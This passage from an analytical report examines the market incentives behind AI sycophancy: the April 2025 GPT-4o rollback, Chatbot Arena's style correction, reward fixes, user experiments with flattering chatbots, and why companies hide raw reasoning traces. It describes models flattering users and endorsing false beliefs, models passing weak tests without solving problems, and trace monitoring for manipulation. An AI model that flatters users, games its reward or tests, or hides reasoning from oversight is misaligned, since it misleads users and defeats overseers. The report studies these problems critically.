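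### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of a company relying too heavily on user approval data is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

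Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, the small group who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the positive signals from users.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which describes the usage figures behind that decision. Four of the employees said that users in the A/B test preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day. By then, return visits had become an important measure of success for the product team.

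The two accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

Complaints began at once. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

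The episode is evidence that approval and return visits can both favour a worse model. It also suggests that customers can object and that a company may respond within days. But the people who complained were OpenAI's most vocal users, and neither account mentions a fall in usage or widespread cancellations. Most users may have liked the update or not noticed it.

Public complaints also worked because the flattery was easy to see. Anyone could post a screenshot of absurd praise, and other people could recognise the problem without expertise. Such pressure may reduce obvious flattery without reducing the persuasive errors that users never notice.

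The rollback did not remove the incentive either. OpenAI returned to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic, because the company wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August 2025 it introduced GPT-5, which validated users less, and some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson told the *Times* that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

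In its first statement after the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help only with errors that users eventually discover. It is also hard to do. Han and colleagues warn that slow signals such as retention are much harder to predict from individual replies.

### Public leaderboards

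Approval can also shape models through public rankings. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2023, visitors enter a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which scores each model rather than each reply. Wen and colleagues note that companies use such ratings to evaluate, train and advertise their models.

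Voters tend to favour long, heavily formatted replies, so in 2024 the site's researchers introduced a correction. They added the difference in style between the two replies to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + γd))).

Here s_A and s_B are the models' strengths, d measures how much longer or more formatted A's reply is, and γ is the effect of that difference, estimated from all the votes. For example, a model that wins 60 percent of its comparisons against a rival leads by 0.41 points. If 0.25 points of that lead come from its longer replies, the corrected lead is 0.16 points, equivalent to winning 54 percent of comparisons. The Arena later made the corrected ranking its default.

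A company can still tune a model to please voters in other ways. In April 2025 Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with a score that put it second on the Arena. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the version it released to the public. The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and the public version ranked far lower when voters tried it. The drop shows how much a company can gain in the rankings by adjusting a model's manner, though it doesn't establish that the experimental version was worse for users.

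Correcting for length and formatting doesn't correct for how much an answer agrees with the voter or how confident it sounds. The correction could also work against legible answers. If including the plain steps in the homeowner's calculation takes more words than giving the recommendation alone, the correction may attribute part of the credit for those steps to style.

### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest adjustment that stops training from increasing sycophancy. They subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. The sales pitch would be such a reply if the homeowner had already been inclined to refinance. With a fifth of raters checking, the penalty would then be 0.12 points, which would exactly cancel the pitch's lead. These replies are hard to detect during training because agreement is often implicit and a model can learn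 to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, compute a reward without human ratings or answer keys. A model answers the same true-or-false question many times, and each time predicts how often the other answers will be "true". An answer scores higher if it is more common than predicted. If 60 percent of the answers are "true" and the typical prediction was 50 percent, each "true" gains ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18 points, and each "false" loses 0.22. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

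After this training, the model changed its answer under user pressure 4 percent of the time, down from 23 percent. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. The method uses a lot of computing, and it rewards the model's own usual answer, so a consistent error would survive. It also needs short answers that a program can count, which mortgage advice seldom provides.

### When a program can check the answer

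For some tasks, a company doesn't need raters. A program can run a model's code against tests, compare a numerical answer with the known solution, or check a formal proof. If the reward depends only on the result, the share of raters who check no longer matters, and a fluent wrong answer gets no reward. Reasoning models get much of their training this way, so approval has much less influence on how they handle these tasks.

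A reward based on a check works only if the check is complete. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which stood in for the few simple tests that people write. The model learned to pass simple tests without getting better at solving the problems. Shapira and colleagues treat a bias in this kind of reward as a mistake in how someone specified the check, while a bias in a reward learned from people may accurately reflect what they prefer.

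Most advice can't be checked completely. A program can confirm that the homeowner needs three years to earn back her $6,000 fee, but not that she will sell in two or that the answer raised everything she should consider. A model may therefore learn arithmetic from a program's checks and its way of giving advice from people's approval, and a customer sees both in the same reply.

Checking only the result doesn't reward readable reasoning either. Two solutions that reach the same correct answer earn the same reward, even if one is clear and the other is tangled. In the ideal case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of both by the same factor, so their relative likelihood doesn't change. In practice, readability can get worse if tangled reasoning reaches correct answers more often. Kirchner and colleagues found that training only for correctness made solutions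 harder for people to evaluate, so a company that wants clear steps has to reward them separately.

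## Do users choose flattering models when they can choose?

People can give a thumbs-up in a second, but they usually think longer before returning to a chatbot or switching to another, and they may reward different qualities when they do. Researchers have studied these preferences mostly with flattery, because a line or two of instructions can make a model more or less flattering.

Flattery is a form of persuasive fluency, since praise makes an answer more welcome whether or not it is correct. Demand for flattery bears on legibility only indirectly, because a model can flatter users and still show its reasoning. It could tell the homeowner that her interest in a lower rate is sensible, then show her the arithmetic for declining the loan. If people choose flattering models, a company can win customers with something other than correctness. None of the experiments below tested whether people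 would give up checkable steps for flattery.

### Approval against disapproval

The best-known evidence that people prefer flattering models comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On everyday requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time. The models' rate was 48 percent higher, apparently meaning percentage points. The comparison counts only replies that explicitly took a side, typically 885 of about 3,000.

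The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time. When users described harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto their work, the models endorsed 47 percent of those acts.

Two experiments then tested how people respond. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes and read an AI reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as the opposite. The table compares the people the AI sided with to those it didn't.

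| | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |

The preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title contained only these two experiments. The *Science* version adds a third, in which the researchers told 801 people that the reply they read came from either a person or an AI, although an AI had written every reply. People gave higher ratings when they believed a person had written the reply. They also gave higher ratings when the reply took their side, rating its quality about 15 percent higher. The published version also analyses letters participants wrote to the other person in the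 dispute. Half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read a critical one.

These results are weaker evidence of demand than they appear. Each person met only one chatbot or reply, so nobody chose between two, and "likelihood of using it again" is a stated intention with nothing at stake. The alternative in the live chats was also unattractive, because the critical model had instructions to treat people's behaviour as unjustified whatever they had done. Someone could prefer a flattering model to that one without much wanting flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

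In the preprint, participants also described the flattering AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Some probably didn't realise they were rewarding flattery, and customers can't avoid flattery they mistake for fair judgment.

### A choice among three chatbots

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people each described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with three unlabelled chatbots. One took their side, one stayed impartial and one challenged them. 54.6 percent picked the flattering one when asked which they would most want to continue talking to, well above the third expected by chance.

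People who picked the flattering chatbot were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was the most objective. Many participants therefore seem to have recognised a difference in style and chosen the chatbot that felt better. Picking a chatbot is closer to a market choice than rating one is, but the choice cost participants nothing.

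In a separate three-week experiment, flattery kept its appeal. Over 12 sessions, people who talked to a flattering chatbot rated the conversations more helpful than people with an impartial one did, and they felt increasingly understood. However, about 16 percent of people with a chatbot didn't finish, and this rate didn't differ significantly between the flattering, impartial and challenging versions. If people strongly disliked being challenged, we might expect more of those with the challenging version to quit, although a $10 bonus for finishing gave them a reason to stay.

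What people say they want from AI is different. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked another group about support with a personal problem, people valued validation much less from an AI than from someone close to them, but valued information about equally from both. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, in which 77 percent wished AI were better at offering alternative viewpoints and corrective information. These people may sincerely want to be challenged and still return to the chatbot that makes them feel understood.

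People also seem to like models that share their views. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) found in an experiment with 1,000 participants that people preferred such models and considered them more trustworthy. A model can share someone's politics and still tell her that her plan is bad, so this preference isn't quite demand for flattery.

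### Making an ordinary chatbot more flattering

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot becomes more flattering than the products people already use. Each of their 1,510 American participants faced ten decisions from a set of 30, most with real money at stake. The decisions included dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments and estimating a tax bill.

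For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. The ordinary chatbot had instructions meant to imitate a consumer product like ChatGPT. The more flattering one had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

Even the ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side, with an average of 62 percent of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more flattering version. But the ordinary chatbot also raised opposing points. For example, when one participant leaned towards signing up for more of a tedious counting job, it agreed that this could increase her earnings but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than expected.

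After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted to use it again. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1 percent of participants, so the answers had a small chance of mattering. They also randomly varied whether the chatbot ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2, which gives a benchmark for the size of the effects.

| | Average | Effect of extra flattery | Effect of the newer model |
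|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

Extra flattery made the chatbot slightly less popular on all three measures, and people cared more about having the better model. The effect on reuse was only weakly significant, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 3 points to almost no change. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people dislike extra flattery, but fairly good evidence that they don't want much more of it for decisions like these.

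The extra-flattering chatbot also made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did, though it apparently reduced their errors by less. We would expect this from persuasive fluency, but it didn't make people more likely to want the chatbot again. A company that measured only its customers' confidence would have picked the wrong version, and measuring repeat use might have prevented that mistake.

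The ordinary chatbot's advice was helpful on the whole. It reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer. It also drew people away from their initial leanings, leaving those who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had expected the chatbot to push them further apart. The more flattering version had almost no effect either way.

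Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants before each conversation whether they would rather talk to an AI about this decision or save the conversation for a later one. People were more likely to want help with complex decisions and those with a correct answer, and less likely to want it with moral ones. They also tended to want help with the tasks where they later found the conversation most useful. For these tasks, at least, people seem to have wanted help more than approval.

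### Are companies supplying more flattery?

If users wanted more and more flattery and companies responded, newer models should flatter more than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by sending their 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning on each decision, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65 percent were less flattering than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less flattering than the enhanced version.

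The first few models were somewhat less flattering than later ones, but since 2024 the upward trend has been small and statistically insignificant. Even if the trend were real and continued, models would take about ten years to become as flattering as the enhanced chatbot.

This doesn't conflict with the high rates of endorsement that Cheng and colleagues found, because flattery can be common without increasing. But the comparison covers only first replies to economic questions, given under the researchers' own instructions. It could miss a rise in flattery that builds up over a long conversation about someone's marriage. About a quarter of the replies contained no recognisable consideration on either side, and the researchers counted these as evenly balanced.

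The flat trend is also ambiguous evidence about demand. Companies may have stopped because users were satisfied, or because they feared another public embarrassment like the GPT-4o update.

### Liking one chatbot and learning from another

Braden Hall and William Hart tested chatbots on relationship problems, the setting where flattery seems most appealing. Their experiment appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, and Lee (2026) summarises it in Korean in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. Each of 438 people picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it and one was a popular model with its default behaviour.

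People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed talking to it more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, though the experiment didn't test whether they had. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thoughts in more detail. Hall and Hart take this as a sign that they were thinking harder, but people may also write at length because they are defending themselves.

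The default model had about the same effect on enjoyment and mental effort as the validating one. A company that made its default more validating might therefore gain little, while one that made it more challenging might lose some goodwill even if customers felt they were learning more. Customers who mainly want to learn from the conversation could still prefer the challenging version, but these participants apparently cared more about how pleasant the conversation was.

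### Why the experiments disagree

People may say they like flattery but choose differently when the choice counts, though this probably isn't the main explanation. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, extra flattery also lowered ratings of usefulness and enjoyment, which carried no incentive. The choices had only a 1 percent chance of affecting one short conversation, which is a weak incentive.

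The topic probably matters more. Someone estimating a tax bill wants the right number and cares little whether her first guess was correct, while someone describing a fight with her sister may want comfort as much as advice. Chatbot Arena votes fit this explanation, since users favoured agreement most strongly when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Across preference data more generally, the effect of flattery is modest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite another study by Cheng's group that found slightly more social flattery in preferred replies than in rejected ones in four datasets.

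Conlon and Schwardmann warn that flattery may do more harm on subjects tied to people's identity or ego. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments on political topics for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) and found that flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme.

Two studies also compared flattery with very different alternatives, and participants preferred flattery in both. Cheng and colleagues compared it with disapproval. Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with a challenging chatbot and an impartial one, and they used a second pass to remove leftover validation from the impartial chatbot's replies, which probably made it less warm than most products on the market. Conlon and Schwardmann compared flattery with an ordinary chatbot, as did Hall and Hart, and extra validation did not make the chatbot clearly more popular in either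 study. Hall and Hart's participants were discussing relationships, so the topic alone can't explain why the results differed.

### Some validation, but not ever more

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of validation people like best. A simple model shows how this could reconcile the experiments. Suppose that validation runs from −10, for a chatbot that condemns whatever the user did, to 10, for one that applauds everything. A user's favourite level is s*, and a chatbot at level s loses appeal according to the square of its distance from that level:

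loss of appeal = (s − s*)².

The levels below are invented, with the user's favourite at 4.

| Chatbot | Level of validation | Loss of appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproving | −8 | 144 |
| Impartial | 0 | 16 |
| Ordinary product | 4 | 0 |
| Flattering | 6 | 4 |

This user would much prefer the flattering chatbot to the disapproving one. She would also choose it over the impartial one, but she likes the ordinary product slightly more. One person with fixed tastes could produce all the main results. She would like a chatbot only slightly less if it flattered her a little more than she preferred, which would also explain why extra flattery hardly affected demand.

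The experiments narrow down the favourite level only if we combine them. Someone who picks the flattering chatbot over the impartial one, but prefers the ordinary product to the flattering one, must have a favourite above 3 (the midpoint between the first two) and below 5, which is near the ordinary product. But the first result comes from personal advice and the second mostly from economic decisions, and the same person may want more validation in one setting than the other. For economic decisions, the favourite could be well below what current models provide, since Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a less flattering version.

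Tastes also differ. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 45 percent of participants chose the impartial or challenging chatbot. That is a large group of potential customers, although a company with a single default chatbot would have reason to please the majority.

The more flattering chatbot also raised fewer opposing considerations, so demand may have fallen slightly because people missed that information, not because they disliked the extra validation. In that case, they might accept almost unlimited warmth as long as the advice stayed informative. The difference matters for legibility because competition limits only the praise if people are tired of it, but if they miss the opposing considerations, they value at least some of the material they would need to question an answer.

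People may also object only to flattery they can recognise, as they did after the GPT-4o update. If so, competition could discourage gushing compliments but still reward one-sided advice given in a measured tone.

### The field data that would decide it

A company could test whether users prefer a particular level of validation by randomly giving customers different amounts of it for several months. At least one version would need to be less flattering than the current product, and every version would need to use the same underlying model and give the same information. If users have a preferred level, return visits and renewals should rise with validation up to a point and then fall. If they always want more, both should keep rising. If they don't care, neither should change much.

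A test of whether users choose flattering models would need to report results separately for each use, because a customer might want reassurance about her family and bluntness about her tax return. It would also need to distinguish visits from payments, since someone may chat every day with a flattering free model and pay for a different one at work. The closest known example is OpenAI's test before the GPT-4o update. Users returned more often to the version that proved too flattering, which is evidence against the idea that people already had as much validation as they wanted. But the update changed several things at once, and the test may have been too short for people to tire of the new version.

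Records of style settings would also help if they showed how many customers switch to a blunter model and are still using it a month later. But many people never change a default, so a company would learn more by asking new customers to try each style on a question of their own and then choose one.

Knowing whether users prefer flattery would not settle whether they want legible reasoning. To measure that, a company would have to vary warmth and checkable steps separately. Customers with a question like the homeowner's would be split into four groups, which would get a recommendation in a warm or neutral tone, with or without the arithmetic. If customers who saw the arithmetic renewed more often in both tones, they would be rewarding legibility. If only the tone affected renewals, the company could drop the arithmetic without losing customers.

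## Why do the leading companies hide raw reasoning, and did customers object?

Something like this experiment happened, unplanned, with reasoning traces between September 2024 and May 2025. OpenAI hid its model's raw traces, a cheaper rival showed its own, OpenAI relaxed its policy somewhat, and Google and Anthropic switched from full traces to summaries. If customers want to read a model's reasoning, some of them should have complained, switched or paid more to keep it. Prices and models also changed during those months, so the comparison is much rougher than a randomised trial.

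### Hidden, shown and hidden again

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), lists user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning trace among the reasons for hiding the trace from users. Users would see a model-written summary instead. OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and said it was teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answers.

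Willison (2024), who builds software on language models, objected the same day in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. He disliked paying for text that OpenAI wouldn't show him and not knowing how the model had handled a complex prompt.

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, instead displayed its model's reasoning steps, beginning with an early preview (*Reasoning Revealed*). It released the full model, R1, on 20 January 2025. A listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, advertised "fully open reasoning tokens" and performance equal to o1's (*DeepSeek*, 2025). At least one seller therefore thought that visible reasoning would attract buyers.

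OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January (Axios, *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy*, 2025). About a week later, it began showing a more detailed account of the model's reasoning, though still not the raw trace (Jackson, *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, 2025). The brief overviews OpenAI had shown until then made it hard for developers to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

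The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to R1. The change is therefore some evidence that the company expected customers to care, but OpenAI was also under general pressure to be more open. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently told Reddit users that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open-sourcing its research.

Several of OpenAI's competitors were more open at first. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a guide from Amazon Web Services. The raw traces of Grok 3 Mini, which xAI released in April 2025, were also accessible, according to Box's *xAI Grok 3 Mini Beta model card*. Google showed Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw traces in AI Studio, a website where developers try its models.

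In May 2025 Anthropic introduced reasoning summaries with its Claude 4 models, saying that only about 5 percent of thought processes were long enough to need one. The same month, Google replaced the raw traces in AI Studio with summaries. It had already removed the raw traces from its API, the interface other companies' software uses to access its models.

### What developers missed

Developers on Google's forum objected to losing the raw reasoning traces in a thread titled *Massive Regression*, whose opening post collected 107 likes. Most of them had used the traces to see where the model had misread a prompt, so they could reword it. One said that without the trace, they noticed misunderstandings too late, which led to repetitive loops that cost more than before. Another had used the traces to decide which parts of a long conversation to keep and which failed attempts to delete.

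Some developers valued the trace because it was blunter than the answer. One wrote that the trace identified flaws in their submitted work that the final reply avoided. Another agreed, and described traces that included both a note that the user was wrong and a decision to stay positive. This fits Young's finding that traces often mention influences that the answers leave out. For these developers, the trace partly offset the model's sycophancy, and a summary that played down the disagreement would remove that benefit.

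Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied in *Massive Regression* that very few people read the traces in the Gemini app, so showing them summaries made a better product. But Kilpatrick wrote that the developers' case made "perfect sense", that Google had kept raw traces in AI Studio for that reason, and that it could explore bringing them back. Kilpatrick could also imagine raw traces becoming a critical requirement for all AI systems as models do more of their work in the reasoning steps.

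Kilpatrick gave no figure for the app, but reading a trace there took little time, so low readership is fairly good evidence that most app users didn't want to read traces. It is weaker evidence about how much they would value a trace when they needed one. Someone who opens a trace once a year, before a decision like the homeowner's, would barely show up in Google's usage data but might value that one reading highly.

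### What companies show in late 2026

Every large American company covered here now withholds raw traces from customers of its main commercial models. The table draws on OpenAI's guide for developers and on Anthropic's *Thinking*, Google's *Gemini thinking*, SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*. SpaceXSI is xAI's name in its current documentation.

| Company | Recent models covered | What a developer can read |
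|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 | A summary, on request |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | A summary, on request |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | A summary, on request |
| SpaceXSI | Grok 4.7 | A summary |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | The full trace |

Anthropic has moved furthest toward hiding raw reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but none of Anthropic's current models has a setting that returns the raw trace, and the newest return a summary only if developers ask for one. Google's documentation was slightly older than the others', but Google still offered only summaries for Gemini 3.6 Flash in August 2026, more than a year after Kilpatrick's reply.

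In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers complained that even summaries of the reasoning sometimes came back empty, although they had requested detailed ones. One reply said occasional empty summaries were expected even with GPT-5.2. OpenAI may also require an organisation to verify its identity before it can use summaries with the latest models.

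Customers can still read the reasoning traces of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, because anyone who has the weights can run the model and see everything it writes. LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, a guide to software for running such models, covers DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen3. OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS, also gives full access to its reasoning text, as a developer noted in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*.

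So whether a company hides its reasoning traces depends more on whether it publishes the model than on whether it is Chinese or American. A company that releases a model's weights can't keep its traces secret, because customers can generate them. It is therefore hard to interpret DeepSeek's openness as a response to demand for legible reasoning, since the traces became visible automatically when it released the weights, which it may have done for other reasons.

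Reasoning can still be legible when the raw trace is hidden. In a sample from Anthropic's guide, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary gives three lines of division, each of which a reader can check in seconds. OpenAI's sample answers a question about the capital of France. Its summary has several sentences about keeping the reply brief and perhaps adding a hint of Parisian charm, and a reader can check only the answer itself. Each company chose its own example, so neither is a measure of typical quality, but they show how much summaries can differ.

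### Which motive explains the hiding?

Companies hide raw reasoning partly because most app users don't read traces, and long ones get in the way. Anthropic also points out that the answer starts arriving sooner if the company doesn't send the thinking first. These are good reasons to leave traces out by default, but they don't explain why a developer who asks for the raw text and is willing to wait for it can't have it.

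OpenAI argued that it could monitor the trace for signs that a model was manipulating the user only if the model wrote freely. It therefore decided not to train the trace to follow its content policies or please users. Without that training, a trace may contain things that a company wouldn't want its product to tell a customer, so OpenAI kept it private.

This reason has some force, because training on approval can make answers more agreeable. If millions of people could read and rate traces, a company would be tempted to make those more agreeable too, and its safety staff would lose a useful source of information. Hiding traces from customers might therefore help keep them reliable for the company. But the company could also publish traces without training on them. Anthropic and Google both showed raw traces for a time and were still able to sell their products.

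Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind the false-trust experiment, told the technology news site VentureBeat that OpenAI may have hidden its traces because people would notice how incoherent they were. Kambhampati called this explanation cynical and offered it only as a possibility. As an example, Kambhampati said that R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem.

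DeepSeek published that text anyway, and the marketplace listing presented it as an attraction. OpenAI also included several of o1's raw traces in its announcement, although it presumably picked good ones. The developers who protested to Google had been reading messy traces and wanted them back. Embarrassment may have made companies more willing to hide their traces, but it seems unlikely to be the main reason.

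Fear of distillation, which means training one model on another's output, explains more of the secrecy, and R1's release showed how well distillation can work. DeepSeek used R1's output to train six smaller models and reported that two of them matched OpenAI's o1-mini. It changed its licence to let others do the same, with the slogan "Distill & commercialize freely!" Willison had already taken OpenAI's phrase "competitive advantage" to mean that it wanted to keep rivals from training on its reasoning traces.

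The best evidence that companies hide reasoning to prevent distillation is that they have since imposed restrictions that inconvenience paying customers. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company tightened its handling of encrypted reasoning to make distillation harder. The new rules covered API accounts created from 31 August 2026 onward on several models, and with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 they cover every account. Anthropic concedes that the rules interfere with some legitimate uses. Some developers have to rework their software, and Anthropic's stopgap can significantly increase the number of tokens they pay for. OpenAI also says it restricts how developers reuse hidden reasoning partly to prevent distillation, and it added restrictions with GPT-6.2.

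A company that only wanted an uncluttered display would have no reason to impose these burdens. Anthropic also cites safety, because a copied model may inherit the original's abilities without its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. It reports industrial-scale distillation through thousands of fake accounts. Both the safety and commercial reasons support hiding raw reasoning, so we can't tell from the policy which matters more to Anthropic.

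Distillation only partly explains the sequence, because Anthropic showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces even though rivals could have copied them as easily as o1's. Perhaps the companies trailing OpenAI had less to lose from being copied and more to gain from looking open, which is roughly what the theory of costly disclosure predicts. R1 may also have persuaded them that copying was a serious threat. In either case, the decision to hide raw traces seems to have depended mainly on competitors, so it is weak evidence of whether customers wanted to read them.

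### Did customers leave?

In the Google thread, one developer reported cancelling a Gemini Advanced subscription over the change and urged others to "vote with your dollars". Another now found R1 more valuable than Gemini, and a third was reconsidering a subscription. The cancellation is the strongest evidence of demand, because the developer gave up a product that had been a favourite until the day before, but it is only one person. The 107 likes required no such sacrifice, and people who were content with summaries had little reason to visit the thread.

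Some users were also angry because they thought a recent version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on certain tasks, and Kilpatrick acknowledged many such reports. Several people in the thread thought the summaries had made the answers worse. Kilpatrick replied that the change was purely cosmetic and that the model still reasoned in full. Even if Google's subscriptions had fallen that month, it would have been hard to tell how much the hidden traces had contributed.

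R1's popularity is also hard to interpret because visible traces were only one of its attractions. It cost $2.19 per million output tokens, far less than o1, and anyone could download it. A hospital that couldn't send patient records to an outside company might have run R1 on its own machines and never read a trace. VentureBeat saw Google's change as an opening for R1 and other open models, but sales or downloads of those models would reflect demand for all their features, not just visible reasoning. To measure demand for legibility alone, we would need to compare two hosts that offered the same open model at the same price and speed, one with the trace and one without.

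OpenAI has data that could better test whether customers value visible reasoning. It began showing more of o3-mini's reasoning a week after releasing the model, and the change did not require a different model. A rise in repeat use or subscriptions just afterwards would suggest that customers valued the extra detail, especially if the rise was larger among people who opened the reasoning. The surge of interest in R1 at the time would complicate the comparison.

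Companies also know how many developers turn on reasoning summaries. Anthropic and Google charge for the full reasoning whether or not a developer requests a summary, so there is no separate charge for requesting one. If hardly any developers do, that would be strong evidence that they are indifferent to summaries, though they might still want the raw trace. Several people in the Google thread said they had no use for the summaries.

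Many customers would stay even if they badly missed the raw traces, because by late 2026 a developer who wants them has to give up the leading closed models, and may lose accuracy or have to rebuild working software. The small number of visible departures therefore doesn't show that customers didn't care. The companies' continued hiding of traces suggests that each expected to lose less from annoyed customers than from being copied. Demand for traces could still be fairly large if the companies think they would lose even more from copying.

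### Paying for reasoning that customers can't count

Developers also pay for the hidden reasoning. Companies usually charge them by the token, a chunk of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In an example from *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a model uses 3,000 tokens of reasoning and writes a 300-token answer. OpenAI charges for about 3,300 output tokens, so the customer can read only about a tenth of the output she pays for.

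Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI also charge for reasoning tokens that customers can't read. Anthropic warns that the number of tokens billed won't match the text in the response, because customers see a summary but pay for the original reasoning. OpenAI and Google report how many reasoning tokens they used, but customers can't check the count. If the company in the example reported 3,600 reasoning tokens instead of 3,000, the bill would rise by 18 percent and the answer would look the same.

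The amount of reasoning therefore becomes a credence attribute, like its quality, and customers have to take the reported count on trust. One protester on Google's forum complained that hidden traces remove any way to audit the bill. Nothing in these examples suggests that a company has misreported its counts, and a large company would risk its reputation by doing so.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that charging by the token gives companies a reason to overcharge, even when customers can read every word. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the company could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer would see the same word and pay twice as much.

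If the company charges r per token and spends c to generate each one, its profit on a reply is

profit = r × (tokens reported) − c × (tokens generated) − (cost of misreporting).

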